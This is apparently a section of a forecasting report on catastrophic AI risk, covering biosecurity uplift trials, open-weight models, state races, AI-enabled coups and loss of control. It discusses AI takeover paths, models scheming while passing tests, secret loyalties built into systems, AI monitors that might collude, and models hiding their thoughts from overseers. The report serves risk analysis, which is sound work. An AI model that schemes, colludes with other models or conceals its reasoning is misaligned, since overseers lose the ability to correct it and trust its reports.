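The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Righetti notes that the trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Results from trials on this scale will usually be about models that newer ones have since surpassed.

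Newer evidence suggests that part of the difficulty was bad advice. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people in the AI group asked for the right materials for a DNA assembly task but only 12 succeeded, which looked like a failure of practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found that many had also asked for wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical step could have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

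The 41% probably overstates how well beginners in general would do, because those who chose correctly may also have been more capable. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial could well find a larger benefit. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, since the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills.

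AI already helps novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The models often did better alone than novices did using them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the laboratory evidence as mixed, and suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Those experts may be more dangerous than novices because they already have many of the practical skills that novices lack.

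Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later, much smaller trial, a planning exercise with 20 participants. The AI developer tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a rival model. The result was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was an outlier. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. A trial of 20 people can't establish that, because it could have missed quite a large effect. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

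### Developers' thresholds

Developers have to decide how to release a model before anyone can run a months-long trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

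Anthropic placed its strongest 2026 models above the first threshold and below the second, CB-2, but with less confidence than before. In June, it called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and in November it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2.

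Placing these models above CB-1 is consistent with the novice trial. The models are about a year newer than those tested in the trial, the threshold concerns people with some technical background, and a model can give meaningful help to a few people without raising the average success rate by much.

Some of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 comes from exercises with human participants, including expert teams. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's findings. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or which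 details mattered. The time savings are estimates by participants and graders, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

The commentator Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that its methods would reveal a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, raised a related concern that the assessment depends heavily on labour-intensive human tests. A threshold that a company defines, tests and interprets itself is useful as a warning, but not as an estimate of the probability of attack.

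Most people also can't use the full abilities of these models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Someone planning an attack would therefore have to defeat the safeguards, get access to Mythos under false pretences, or find a comparable model without safeguards.

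### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, modify and privately run the model. This is useful for research and for organisations that don't want to send their data to an AI company. But developers can't monitor private copies, ban a dangerous user or withdraw the model if it proves too capable.

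In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models matched the cybersecurity abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, but $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

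In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on the research group's cyber index. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened again. On either estimate, if a closed model would be dangerous without its safeguards, people may be able to download an open model with similar abilities within a year.

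Open models also tend to have weaker safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given.

If the four-to-seven-month gap also applied to biology, an open model comparable to Mythos 5 would appear roughly between October 2026 and January 2027. AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other fields, and it isn't clear that open developers can reproduce the large jump in ability that closed models made in spring 2026. But unless the gap in biology is much longer, safeguards on closed models can delay misuse of a given ability by months rather than decades.

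### Attack and defence

Defenders have those months too, and they can use the best closed models. Barak thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Software companies neglect security because programmers' time is expensive and new features bring in more money. If writing code costs almost nothing, a company no longer has to choose between security and new features. AI could also help prove mathematically that important programs are free of certain faults. A hospital that can't afford a security team could have AI agents install updates and watch its network day and night. If defenders control much more computing power than attackers, they may also find weaknesses first.

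Barak allows that attackers may adopt new tools before defenders do, so the early years could be worse. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, took a similar view in a 2026 consultation listed in Kearney's *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (2026). They expect AI to increase cybersecurity risks in the near term, but think it can strengthen security in the long run with enough investment and coordination.

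The near term is difficult for defenders because a security fix can show an attacker where the fault was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Finding faults faster therefore helps only if people also receive the repairs faster, which is easier for a browser that updates itself than for old hospital equipment.

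Barak is less sure about biology. Defenders can improve disease surveillance, vaccines, protective equipment and the screening of DNA orders, but all of these face physical limits. Vaccinating a country, for example, takes much longer than sending out a software update. He thinks models that refuse to answer dangerous questions "buy time" to build these defences, since open models will eventually make the information available. He also thinks monitoring deters people better than refusal, because an attacker who expects only a refusal loses nothing by asking.

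The hope that safety will follow a dangerous transition depends on the balance between attack and defence. Misuse is a temporary danger if defence eventually wins, but if attackers keep the advantage in biology, the danger will last beyond the first decade, for as long as people can get the tools.

### From serious harm to a lost future

Misuse could cause terrible harm without preventing a good future. For a single attack to do so directly, it would have to become a global catastrophe, and humanity would have to fail to recover:

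P(future lost to an attack) = P(serious attack) × P(global catastrophe | serious attack) × P(no recovery | global catastrophe)

In an invented example, a forecaster puts these at 30%, 5% and 10%. She can then think a serious attack quite likely and still give only a 0.15% chance that one destroys humanity's future.

Actual forecasts of serious harm are lower than her 30%, at least for disease over a single year. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among those who answered both surveys, the median probability fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the results of the novice trial. These figures include laboratory accidents and attacks that do not involve AI, so the probability of an outbreak due to AI misuse must be smaller. The threshold for a global catastrophe is also about 8,000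 times as many deaths.

The forecasters would raise their risk estimates if they saw evidence of more dangerous models, but not in proportion. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median for 2028 rose to 0.7%. That is roughly double their original estimate, although AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the imagined trial. This makes sense if even someone with good laboratory skills would still have to obtain materials, avoid detection and want to kill people.

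Forecasters have several reasons to give the last two steps of the calculation low probabilities. Most attackers want money, territory or political change, none of which is much use in a ruined world. People also change their behaviour during an epidemic, and Barak notes that governments used stay-at-home orders against Covid-19. Some communities are remote, and survivors can rebuild. Unlike a pathogen, a hostile AI might plan around their efforts and keep working to prevent a recovery. This difference explains why someone can expect misuse first and still think takeover is the greater threat to humanity's future.

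These reasons are weaker against a novel weapon designed to overcome existing defences, so the CB-2 threshold matters more here than CB-1. They are also weaker against several attacks at once. Some forecasters do give misuse a substantial share of the risk. Bentham's Bulldog's 8% estimate, for instance, is far higher than the outbreak forecasts would imply, though those forecasts cover only one year and one kind of harm.

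The response to an attack could also do more damage than the attack itself, as in Barak's scenario, where a limited terrorist attack helps bring on a war. The calculation above leaves out this possibility because the attack by itself never becomes a global catastrophe. A forecaster who includes it needs to estimate how governments would respond, as well as how many people the attack would kill.

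## Competition between states and seizure of power

Governments could make AI catastrophic even without a terrorist attack to provoke them. Ben Goertzel divides AI's development into three phases and most fears the middle one, from AGI to superintelligence, largely because of who would control the technology. He told Shapira that the choice in those years seems to be between groups in every country doing their own thing with human-level AGI, and Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin each controlling a big AGI. He likes the idea of a benevolent, democratic world government, but can't see how one would emerge in the next few years.

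Goertzel also has a technical reason to worry about this middle phase. He says he has convinced himself mathematically that a well-designed superintelligence with good goals would probably keep them while rewriting its own code, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He has not managed to show this for a system of roughly human intelligence, which can't simulate nearly as much. He is therefore least sure that goals would stay stable in the AIs that rival leaders would control. He also suspects, by intuition, that an AI is more likely to go rogue and try to conquer the others during this phase than after it. Because he sees danger from both people and AIs in the middle phase, his account doesn't fit the view that the threat comes first from people and later from machines.

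Unemployment could make this phase worse. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Goertzel warns that automation may destroy jobs faster than new ones appear, and that many countries could not afford a universal basic income. He thinks this could lead to terrorism and "fascist crackdowns", and that such conditions could determine whether early AGI develops well or badly.

Goertzel doesn't put a number on any of this. When Shapira asked for his p(doom), Goertzel answered "π percent", as a joke about a question he considers unanswerable. He would say only that a figure below 0.01% seemed optimistic about geopolitics, since a conflict over Taiwan could turn into a nuclear war without any AGI. He also has an interest in the matter, because his organisations build decentralised AI, which he presents as the alternative to AI controlled by presidents and large companies.

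### How a race shortens safety work

The race between leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, is likely to intensify as AGI approaches, according to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A race is dangerous mainly because safety work takes time, and the smaller a country's lead, the less time it can spend on that work without falling behind.

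A country can raise the risk that a rival loses control of its AI without attacking anyone, by shortening the rival's lead. Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of escaping control if its makers release it immediately, and every six months of safety work halves that risk. A country with a one-year lead can spend the whole year on safety work and reduce the risk to 5%. If spies steal its research and cut the lead to six months, it can only reduce the risk to 10% before its rival catches up. With no lead, it faces the full 20%.

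Goertzel fears that a "Trump AI" and a "Xi Jinping AI" would each have to modify itself faster than the other, with less and less time for safety tests. His own team provides a small example of such tests. It is experimenting with OmegaClaw, an AI agent that can rewrite its own code and has occasionally modified itself into a state where it no longer works. The team responded by having it make a copy of itself and test each change on the copy first, which is sensible but takes longer.

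A government can know that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and still decide to race. Suppose it believes that slowing down would cut that risk by 15 percentage points but raise the chance of a rival winning by 30. It will race if it thinks a rival's victory would be more than half as bad as a catastrophe. If the rival government makes the same calculation, both race, the risk of catastrophe rises, and neither improves its chance of winning. Both would do better if they slowed down together, but each would need a way to check that the other had done so.

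Private developers can reason similarly. Shapira asked Goertzel to imagine a dial that would double the speed of everyone's AI research. Goertzel said he would turn it up, because he thinks he can reach AGI before big technology companies and the Chinese government, and that he would still be first if everyone sped up. Many of his competitors presumably also expect to be first.

Security officials seem aware of the trade-off between the strategic need to deploy AI and risks such as loss of control. Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 survey that asked them to weigh the two. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership. This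 seems to mean that most of them think the risk has already reached the most they would accept to stay ahead. Their answers are policy judgements by people in security jobs and don't establish how large the risk is.

Rivalry gives governments one reason to invest in safety, because a military AI that ignores orders is of no use to the military that built it. This incentive is weaker for faults that might appear only after deployment than for faults that show up early, because governments must weigh a possible fault against the risk of letting the other side deploy first.

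### When a lead makes an attack attractive

A large lead in AI leaves more time for safety work, but it can also frighten a rival into attacking. Suppose two states disagree over a territory worth 100 points. The weaker state has a 40% chance of winning a war today, and the war would do it 15 points of damage, so fighting is worth 25 points. In two years the stronger state will have an AI that can locate all the weaker state's submarines, and the weaker state will have to accept whatever it is offered, perhaps 5 points, so it is better off fighting now. The stronger state could avoid the war by promising it 30 points, and both would prefer that outcome, but nothing would make the stronger state keep its promise once it had the AI.

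*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang, argues that states could use this fear to keep the peace. It calls the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and bombing data centres if necessary. In theory, no state will make the attempt, because every state knows how its rivals would respond. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the other side would retaliate.

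Critics have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI research advances gradually and much of it is invisible from outside, so a state may strike at a project that was years from success or fail to notice one that was nearly finished. Bombing a data centre also destroys the computers but not the knowledge, and copies of the model may exist elsewhere. Under nuclear deterrence, a state holds back unless it is attacked, but a state that sabotages an AI project attacks first, in peacetime, and must trust the other side to see the attack as limited. If the other side doesn't, the sabotage could start a war.

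The plan also works only if there is a target to sabotage. Goertzel wants to run AGI on a global network of machines with no central owner, so there would be no single building for a hostile air force to bomb. The network would also make the system harder for anyone to switch off if it went wrong.

Forecasts of war don't isolate the risk from AI. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, listed forecasts alongside *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025) that gave a 49% chance that armed conflict between the United States and China will kill at least 100 people before 2050, and an 8% chance that a third world war will have happened by five years after AGI arrives. Neither forecast specifies whether AI would be the cause. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan could well begin before either government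 takes AGI seriously, and cites China's military build-up and its specialised invasion barges. A forecaster who gives a 15% chance of a great-power war, and thinks it would be 10% in a world without advanced AI, should count only 5 percentage points as AI risk.

A war unrelated to AI could still change what happens with AI later. It might push governments to develop military AI faster and make them less willing to agree on joint safety rules. But a war that destroyed Taiwan's factories, which make most of the world's advanced AI chips, could delay AGI by years.

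Military AI could also do serious harm without a great-power war. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, forecasters considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that they most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, ahead of people deliberately turning AI into a weapon. The last two categories may overlap, since a missile system that kills people on a general's orders might belong in either. The threshold is also far too low for these forecasts to be much evidence about threats to humanity's survival.

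### Taking power without followers

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators depend on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. Those people can refuse. If a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it regardless of what the others do, the chance that all 20 go along is 12%. If AI reduces the number needed to two, the chance rises to 81%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but needing fewer people still helps the plotter.

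*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a coup would become easier if AI surpassed top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into AI systems, so that military robots pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Senior people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until nobody can stop the group. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects. They also think a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy.

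*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to such a coup. The military could seize power, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The last route is the closest to ordinary politics, and experts on the LEAP panel expect rapid AI progress to make democratic backsliding more likely. Goertzel's worry about unemployment is also relevant, because a general strike can bring down a government that needs workers but is a much weaker threat if machines do most of the work.

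Almost all of the 350 foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, agreed that AI labs are already gaining power relative to the public sector (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*). This gives some support to the idea that an AI company's leaders could become political rivals to the state. But gaining influence is much less than staging a coup, and the survey doesn't show that anyone intends to stage one.

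Some remedies for seizures of power conflict with those for terrorism. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, increasing government oversight of AI projects, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also want AI projects to share their frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, so that no small group has exclusive access. But a company trying to stop terrorists from making a pathogen would want as few people as possible to use its most capable model. Sharing the model with courts, legislatures and rival agencies, but not the public, might satisfy both aims, provided none of them leaks it.

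### The danger of an AI that obeys

An AI army that always put the president's wishes above the law would be aligned in the sense that it did what its operator wanted. Democracies rely on soldiers and officials who sometimes refuse orders, and replacing them with AI that never refuses would remove that protection. Progress on alignment could therefore make it more likely that people use AI to seize power, even as it makes a takeover by AI itself less likely.

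The two dangers also differ in how long they last. If researchers learn how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people give them, much of the danger from misalignment goes away, but the danger from obedient AI remains for as long as the systems exist, because a trustworthy leader may change or have an untrustworthy successor. If the chance of someone using such systems to seize power were 0.5% a year, the chance of it happening within 50 years would be about 22%. A constant yearly risk is a crude assumption, since institutions might learn to protect themselves, but it shows why this danger is hard to fit into a forecast in which humanity is safe after a few dangerous years.

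A seizure of power also affects a different part of the calculation from most other dangers. A permanent human dictatorship counts as survival, so a forecaster who expects one should lower P(good | survival), not P(survival). A forecaster who says that seizure of power is the main danger of the transition, and also that the future will almost certainly be good if humanity survives, either is using a different definition of survival or has left dictatorship out of P(good | survival).

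A lasting dictatorship may be less likely than this suggests. Monopolies on powerful technology have tended to be short, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Several states or companies with obedient AI might also keep one another in check. But an AI that speeds up AI research could help the leader extend its lead, which nuclear weapons did not do for the United States. A balance between several AI powers would also bring back the risks of racing and war.

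Developers could instead train AI systems to refuse orders that break the law or help someone take power. This would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. But an AI that is allowed to overrule its operators has to judge when to do so, and if its judgement is bad, its refusals could make it harder to correct. That risk may be acceptable for a narrow rule against helping with coups, but it would be much greater if the AI were generally allowed to resist bad leaders.

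### Where misuse ends and loss of control begins

If a general orders an AI to seize the capital and it hands him power, he has misused the AI. If it keeps power for itself, humans have lost control, even though the AI followed orders until the last step. The general might also rule for years, delegate more and more decisions to the AI, and then find that he can't take them back, even though the AI may never have rebelled.

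Secret loyalties make it even harder to distinguish misuse from loss of control. If a general's AI obeys the engineer who trained it, it has escaped the general's control but is working as the engineer intended. Investigators would have to find the hidden instruction to tell this apart from misalignment, and they might be unable to investigate.

A human coup attempt could also cause an AI takeover. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily have other humans keep it under control, so a misaligned system could very easily seize power for itself. The commenter also saw some reassurance in coups that succeed. If an AI capable of taking over a country hands power back to the person who asked for it, alignment seems to be working, though a failed or unfinished attempt wouldn't provide that evidence.

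Suppose a forecaster gives AI takeover a 20% chance and no takeover 80%, then realises she forgot human coups and gives them 10%. If she takes the 10 points from both outcomes in proportion, AI takeover falls to 18% and no takeover to 72%. The commenter thinks more than 8 of the 10 points should come from no takeover. If all of them did, AI takeover would stay at 20% and no takeover would fall to 70%.

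### Does competition dominate?

Someone who says that rivalry between states is the main danger may mean that states will destroy humanity with their weapons, or that their rivalry will lead to a disaster of some other kind. An invented forecast shows how much this matters. It uses the earlier example in which a race raises the risk of losing control from 5% to 20%, and counts each disaster once, by its final cause:

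| Final cause of disaster | With rivalry | Without rivalry | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| Power seizure | 5% | 4% | 1 |
| Loss of control | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| Total | 27% | 9.5% | 17.5 |

When the risk is divided by final cause, loss of control accounts for 74% and war for only 7%. But ending the rivalry would remove 65% of the risk, nearly all of it by preventing losses of control. The forecaster could therefore describe either rogue AI or geopolitical competition as the greatest danger without changing her numbers.

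The evidence that war would directly destroy humanity's future is fairly weak. *Great power conflict*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a best guess of between 0.05% and 2% for the chance that war of any kind directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. The top of that range is 40 times the bottom. If the chance of a world war were 8%, as in the Metaculus forecast, the range would imply that between one in 160 and one in four world wars would end in existential catastrophe. This comparison is rough because the two forecasts cover different periods.

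Security professionals ranked adversarial misuse as the top AI threat to US national security in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Of the respondents, 72% placed it among the three greatest threats, ahead of automated disinformation. This supports the view that people are the more pressing problem, but a threat can be very serious for one country's security without threatening humanity. Adversaries also include criminals and terrorists, not just rival states.

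The case for competition as an indirect cause is stronger, because it assumes only that hurried developers make more mistakes, which is plausible. How many more is unknown, so the 15 points in the table could as easily be 3. Goertzel fears that an AGI built for domination will turn into a malevolent superintelligence. Competition would be an indirect cause of that outcome, which would appear in the table under loss of control.

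Ending the rivalry could also create dangers. If the United States and China merged their AI projects, they would no longer need to race, but the few people running the joint project would have no competitors to restrain them. Suppose this raised the risk of power seizure in the right-hand scenario from 4% to 10%. The total risk would then be 15.5%, and cooperation would remove 11.5 points of risk instead of 17.5. Cooperation would still be well worthwhile on these numbers, but if the race added only 3 points to the risk of losing control, the merger would make the world slightly more dangerous.

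## Loss of control: why some place it later and others soon

The 20% risk of losing control in that example was only an illustration. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to estimate the real risk step by step. He wrote before ChatGPT, so his figures are now mainly of historical interest, but his steps still help show where forecasters disagree.

Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand what gaining or losing power would lead to. He then assigned probabilities to six premises about the years up to 2070:

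| Premise | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
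| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He found the difficulty of building safe systems especially hard to judge. He thought it would be very difficult to make an AI that would never seek power under any conditions. But developers need only an AI that doesn't seek power in the situations it meets, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many faults before release, unless the AI was hiding them. He also thought that even a trillion dollars of damage, which he equated to about six Hurricane Katrinas, would fall far short of defeating humanity.

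Carlsmith left out disasters in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so his 5% estimate covers only misalignment. He warned readers not to rely on it much. When he entered his lowest and highest plausible values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Expecting powerful AI sooner can't fully explain the change. Even if he had become certain of the first premise, his estimate would have risen to only 7.9% with the others unchanged, so he had probably also become more pessimistic about at least one later step.

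Some readers thought Carlsmith's method understated the risk. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that he asked what it would take to avoid a catastrophe, instead of what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that reached 2070 unharmed but had no reliable way of controlling its AI systems would count as a success in the table, even though it was still in great danger. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, which the commenter thought was far too confident.

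Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by restating the argument with three premises, and again in terms of things going well. Each version gave about the same answer. He didn't think this proved much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

### Why takeover may be further off

Carlsmith's 5% covers any date up to 2070, so it can't show whether takeover would come before or after a catastrophic act of misuse. People who expect takeover later usually emphasise that holding power is harder than doing damage. An AI that breaks into a company's computers has done serious damage, but to take over it would also have to keep itself running while billions of people tried to stop it. It might need money, workers, weapons or new technology, and some of that requires laboratories and physical experiments, which take time. No AI system has yet done anything close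 to this.

The gap also gives people time to react. Carlsmith expected failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, to become gradually more serious, and thought people might well contain them and then change the rules. Accidents have led several countries to build fewer nuclear power plants, and scientists have largely avoided cloning humans. But such correction could fail if AI improved very quickly, if safer methods cost more than risky ones, or if misaligned systems behaved well until they could win. Competition between states and companies makes the first two more likely.

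Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, rank losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. The mildest, "deviations", cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain, and the 2026 break-ins probably belong in this group. The most severe lead to human extinction. How far a fault spreads depends partly on the system's ability, but also on where people use it, what it can reach and what they authorise it to do. A hospital's scheduling model that can't send messages outside the building is less dangerous than the same model with control of a power grid.

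People could postpone loss of control by giving AI systems less access. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to make people give them more, and wrote that the threat could grow significantly within a couple of years. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a catastrophe as soon as something goes wrong. They think solving alignment would not remove the danger, because an ordinary malfunction might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They don't give numerical probabilities.

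In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak describes the faults of today's models as "bounded misalignment", meaning that when a model fails to do what its user wants, the failure is still related to the task. A model might follow the letter of an instruction but miss its point or, to finish the task, break a rule any sensible person would have followed. In Barak's view, models don't generally pretend to do one task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal.

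If Barak is right, developers can use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A monitor may miss things, but it won't collude with the model it checks. Suppose each monitor catches 80% of serious failures and their mistakes are unrelated. Three monitors would then miss only 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three were colluding with the model, adding more like them would achieve nothing. Barak adds that a monitor can even be stronger than the model it checks, whereas someone who suspected models of scheming would trust only weaker monitors.

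The 0.8% is too optimistic if the monitors' mistakes are related, as failures in the Swiss cheese model can be. Monitors built in similar ways could all miss the same problem even if none of them intends to deceive. Bounded misalignment makes monitoring possible, but it doesn't guarantee that monitoring is good enough for an AI that controls weapons.

Barak's evidence is that models are already capable of long, complicated plans, yet he sees no sign of the secret long-term goals that takeover stories usually need. He cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, where even the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. Someone could object that models good enough at scheming to escape detection would also show no sign of such goals. Barak accepts that testing for scheming will get harder as models become better at recognising tests, and he wants developers to monitor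 models throughout training for a chance of catching scheming while models are still bad at it.

Barak is less sure what happens when AI does AI research. The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, each generation of AI helps build and align the next, until a badly misaligned one deliberately makes its successor worse. Barak finds this much more realistic than a single AI suddenly escaping. He still considers the scenario unlikely and expects warning signs, but he doesn't rule it out.

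Barak's own version has no clear generations. He imagines misalignment changing continuously as AI improves itself, and he expects it to either shrink or grow because staying exactly the same would be a strange coincidence. Either change would compound. Over ten rounds of improvement, removing a tenth of the misalignment each round would leave about 35% of it, while adding a tenth each round would multiply it by about 2.6. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with enough effort and investment, without any new discovery, but he writes that this "remains to be seen". His case for expecting takeover later is therefore weakest for the period when AI runs AI research, which may be close.

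### Why it may come soon

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, spread evenly over a decade, is at least about 1% a year. Carlsmith's original 5%, spread over the 49 years to 2070, is about 0.1% a year. They were not estimating quite the same thing. Hubinger counted only human extinction and did not separate misuse from loss of control, while Carlsmith included futures in which people survive without power. Even so, Hubinger's figure implies a much more urgent danger than Carlsmith's.

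According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026), Hubinger reassured the public that Anthropic was "trying its best". Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself. He expected systems that could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power.

The engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science and take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. This is a good reason to distrust the number's precision. Hubinger does have relevant knowledge from his job, where he can see how well alignment methods work on the newest models, but he can't learn there how often a failed method leads to everyone's death. The objection applies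 equally to a confident estimate of 0.1%.

Geoffrey Irving gives a much higher figure. He worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, though the deaths might come later.

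Irving thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone, according to a summary of his essay in *Media Monitor* (2026). It would need to hack into computers to take them over and move between them, persuade people to act for it, hide its thoughts from humans, and plan and coordinate with other AI agents. He thinks these skills are very close to abilities that companies train for on purpose. For example, an AI that writes software well knows a lot about breaking into it, and companies want agents that work well in teams.

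Irving's list seriously challenges the argument that takeover needs abilities AI doesn't yet have. If the list is right, commercial progress will supply the missing skill without anyone having to invent a new kind of machine. Irving also thinks the latest and most capable models are increasingly able to conceal their thoughts, which would make Barak's monitors less effective. But the list doesn't specify how much of each skill an AI would need. Many people can hack, persuade, keep secrets and plan, and none of them could defeat everyone else.

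Irving uses the 50% figure to show that experts haven't settled the most basic questions about AI safety, and he thinks they won't until it is too late to change course. He doesn't claim the figure is precise. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify 50%, because the estimate depends on which risks seem plausible. Someone torn equally between a 1% risk and a 99% risk should say 50%, but someone torn equally between 1% and 20% should say about 10%. A reader who shares Irving's uncertainty would still need his reasons for taking the high figures seriously. His conclusion that AI development should pause now depends less on the exact number, since a 10% chance of killing everyone would also be a strong argument for stopping.

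The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, is more pessimistic still. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. It argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that these would very probably be the wrong ones, and that humans could not survive an opponent so much more capable than they are.

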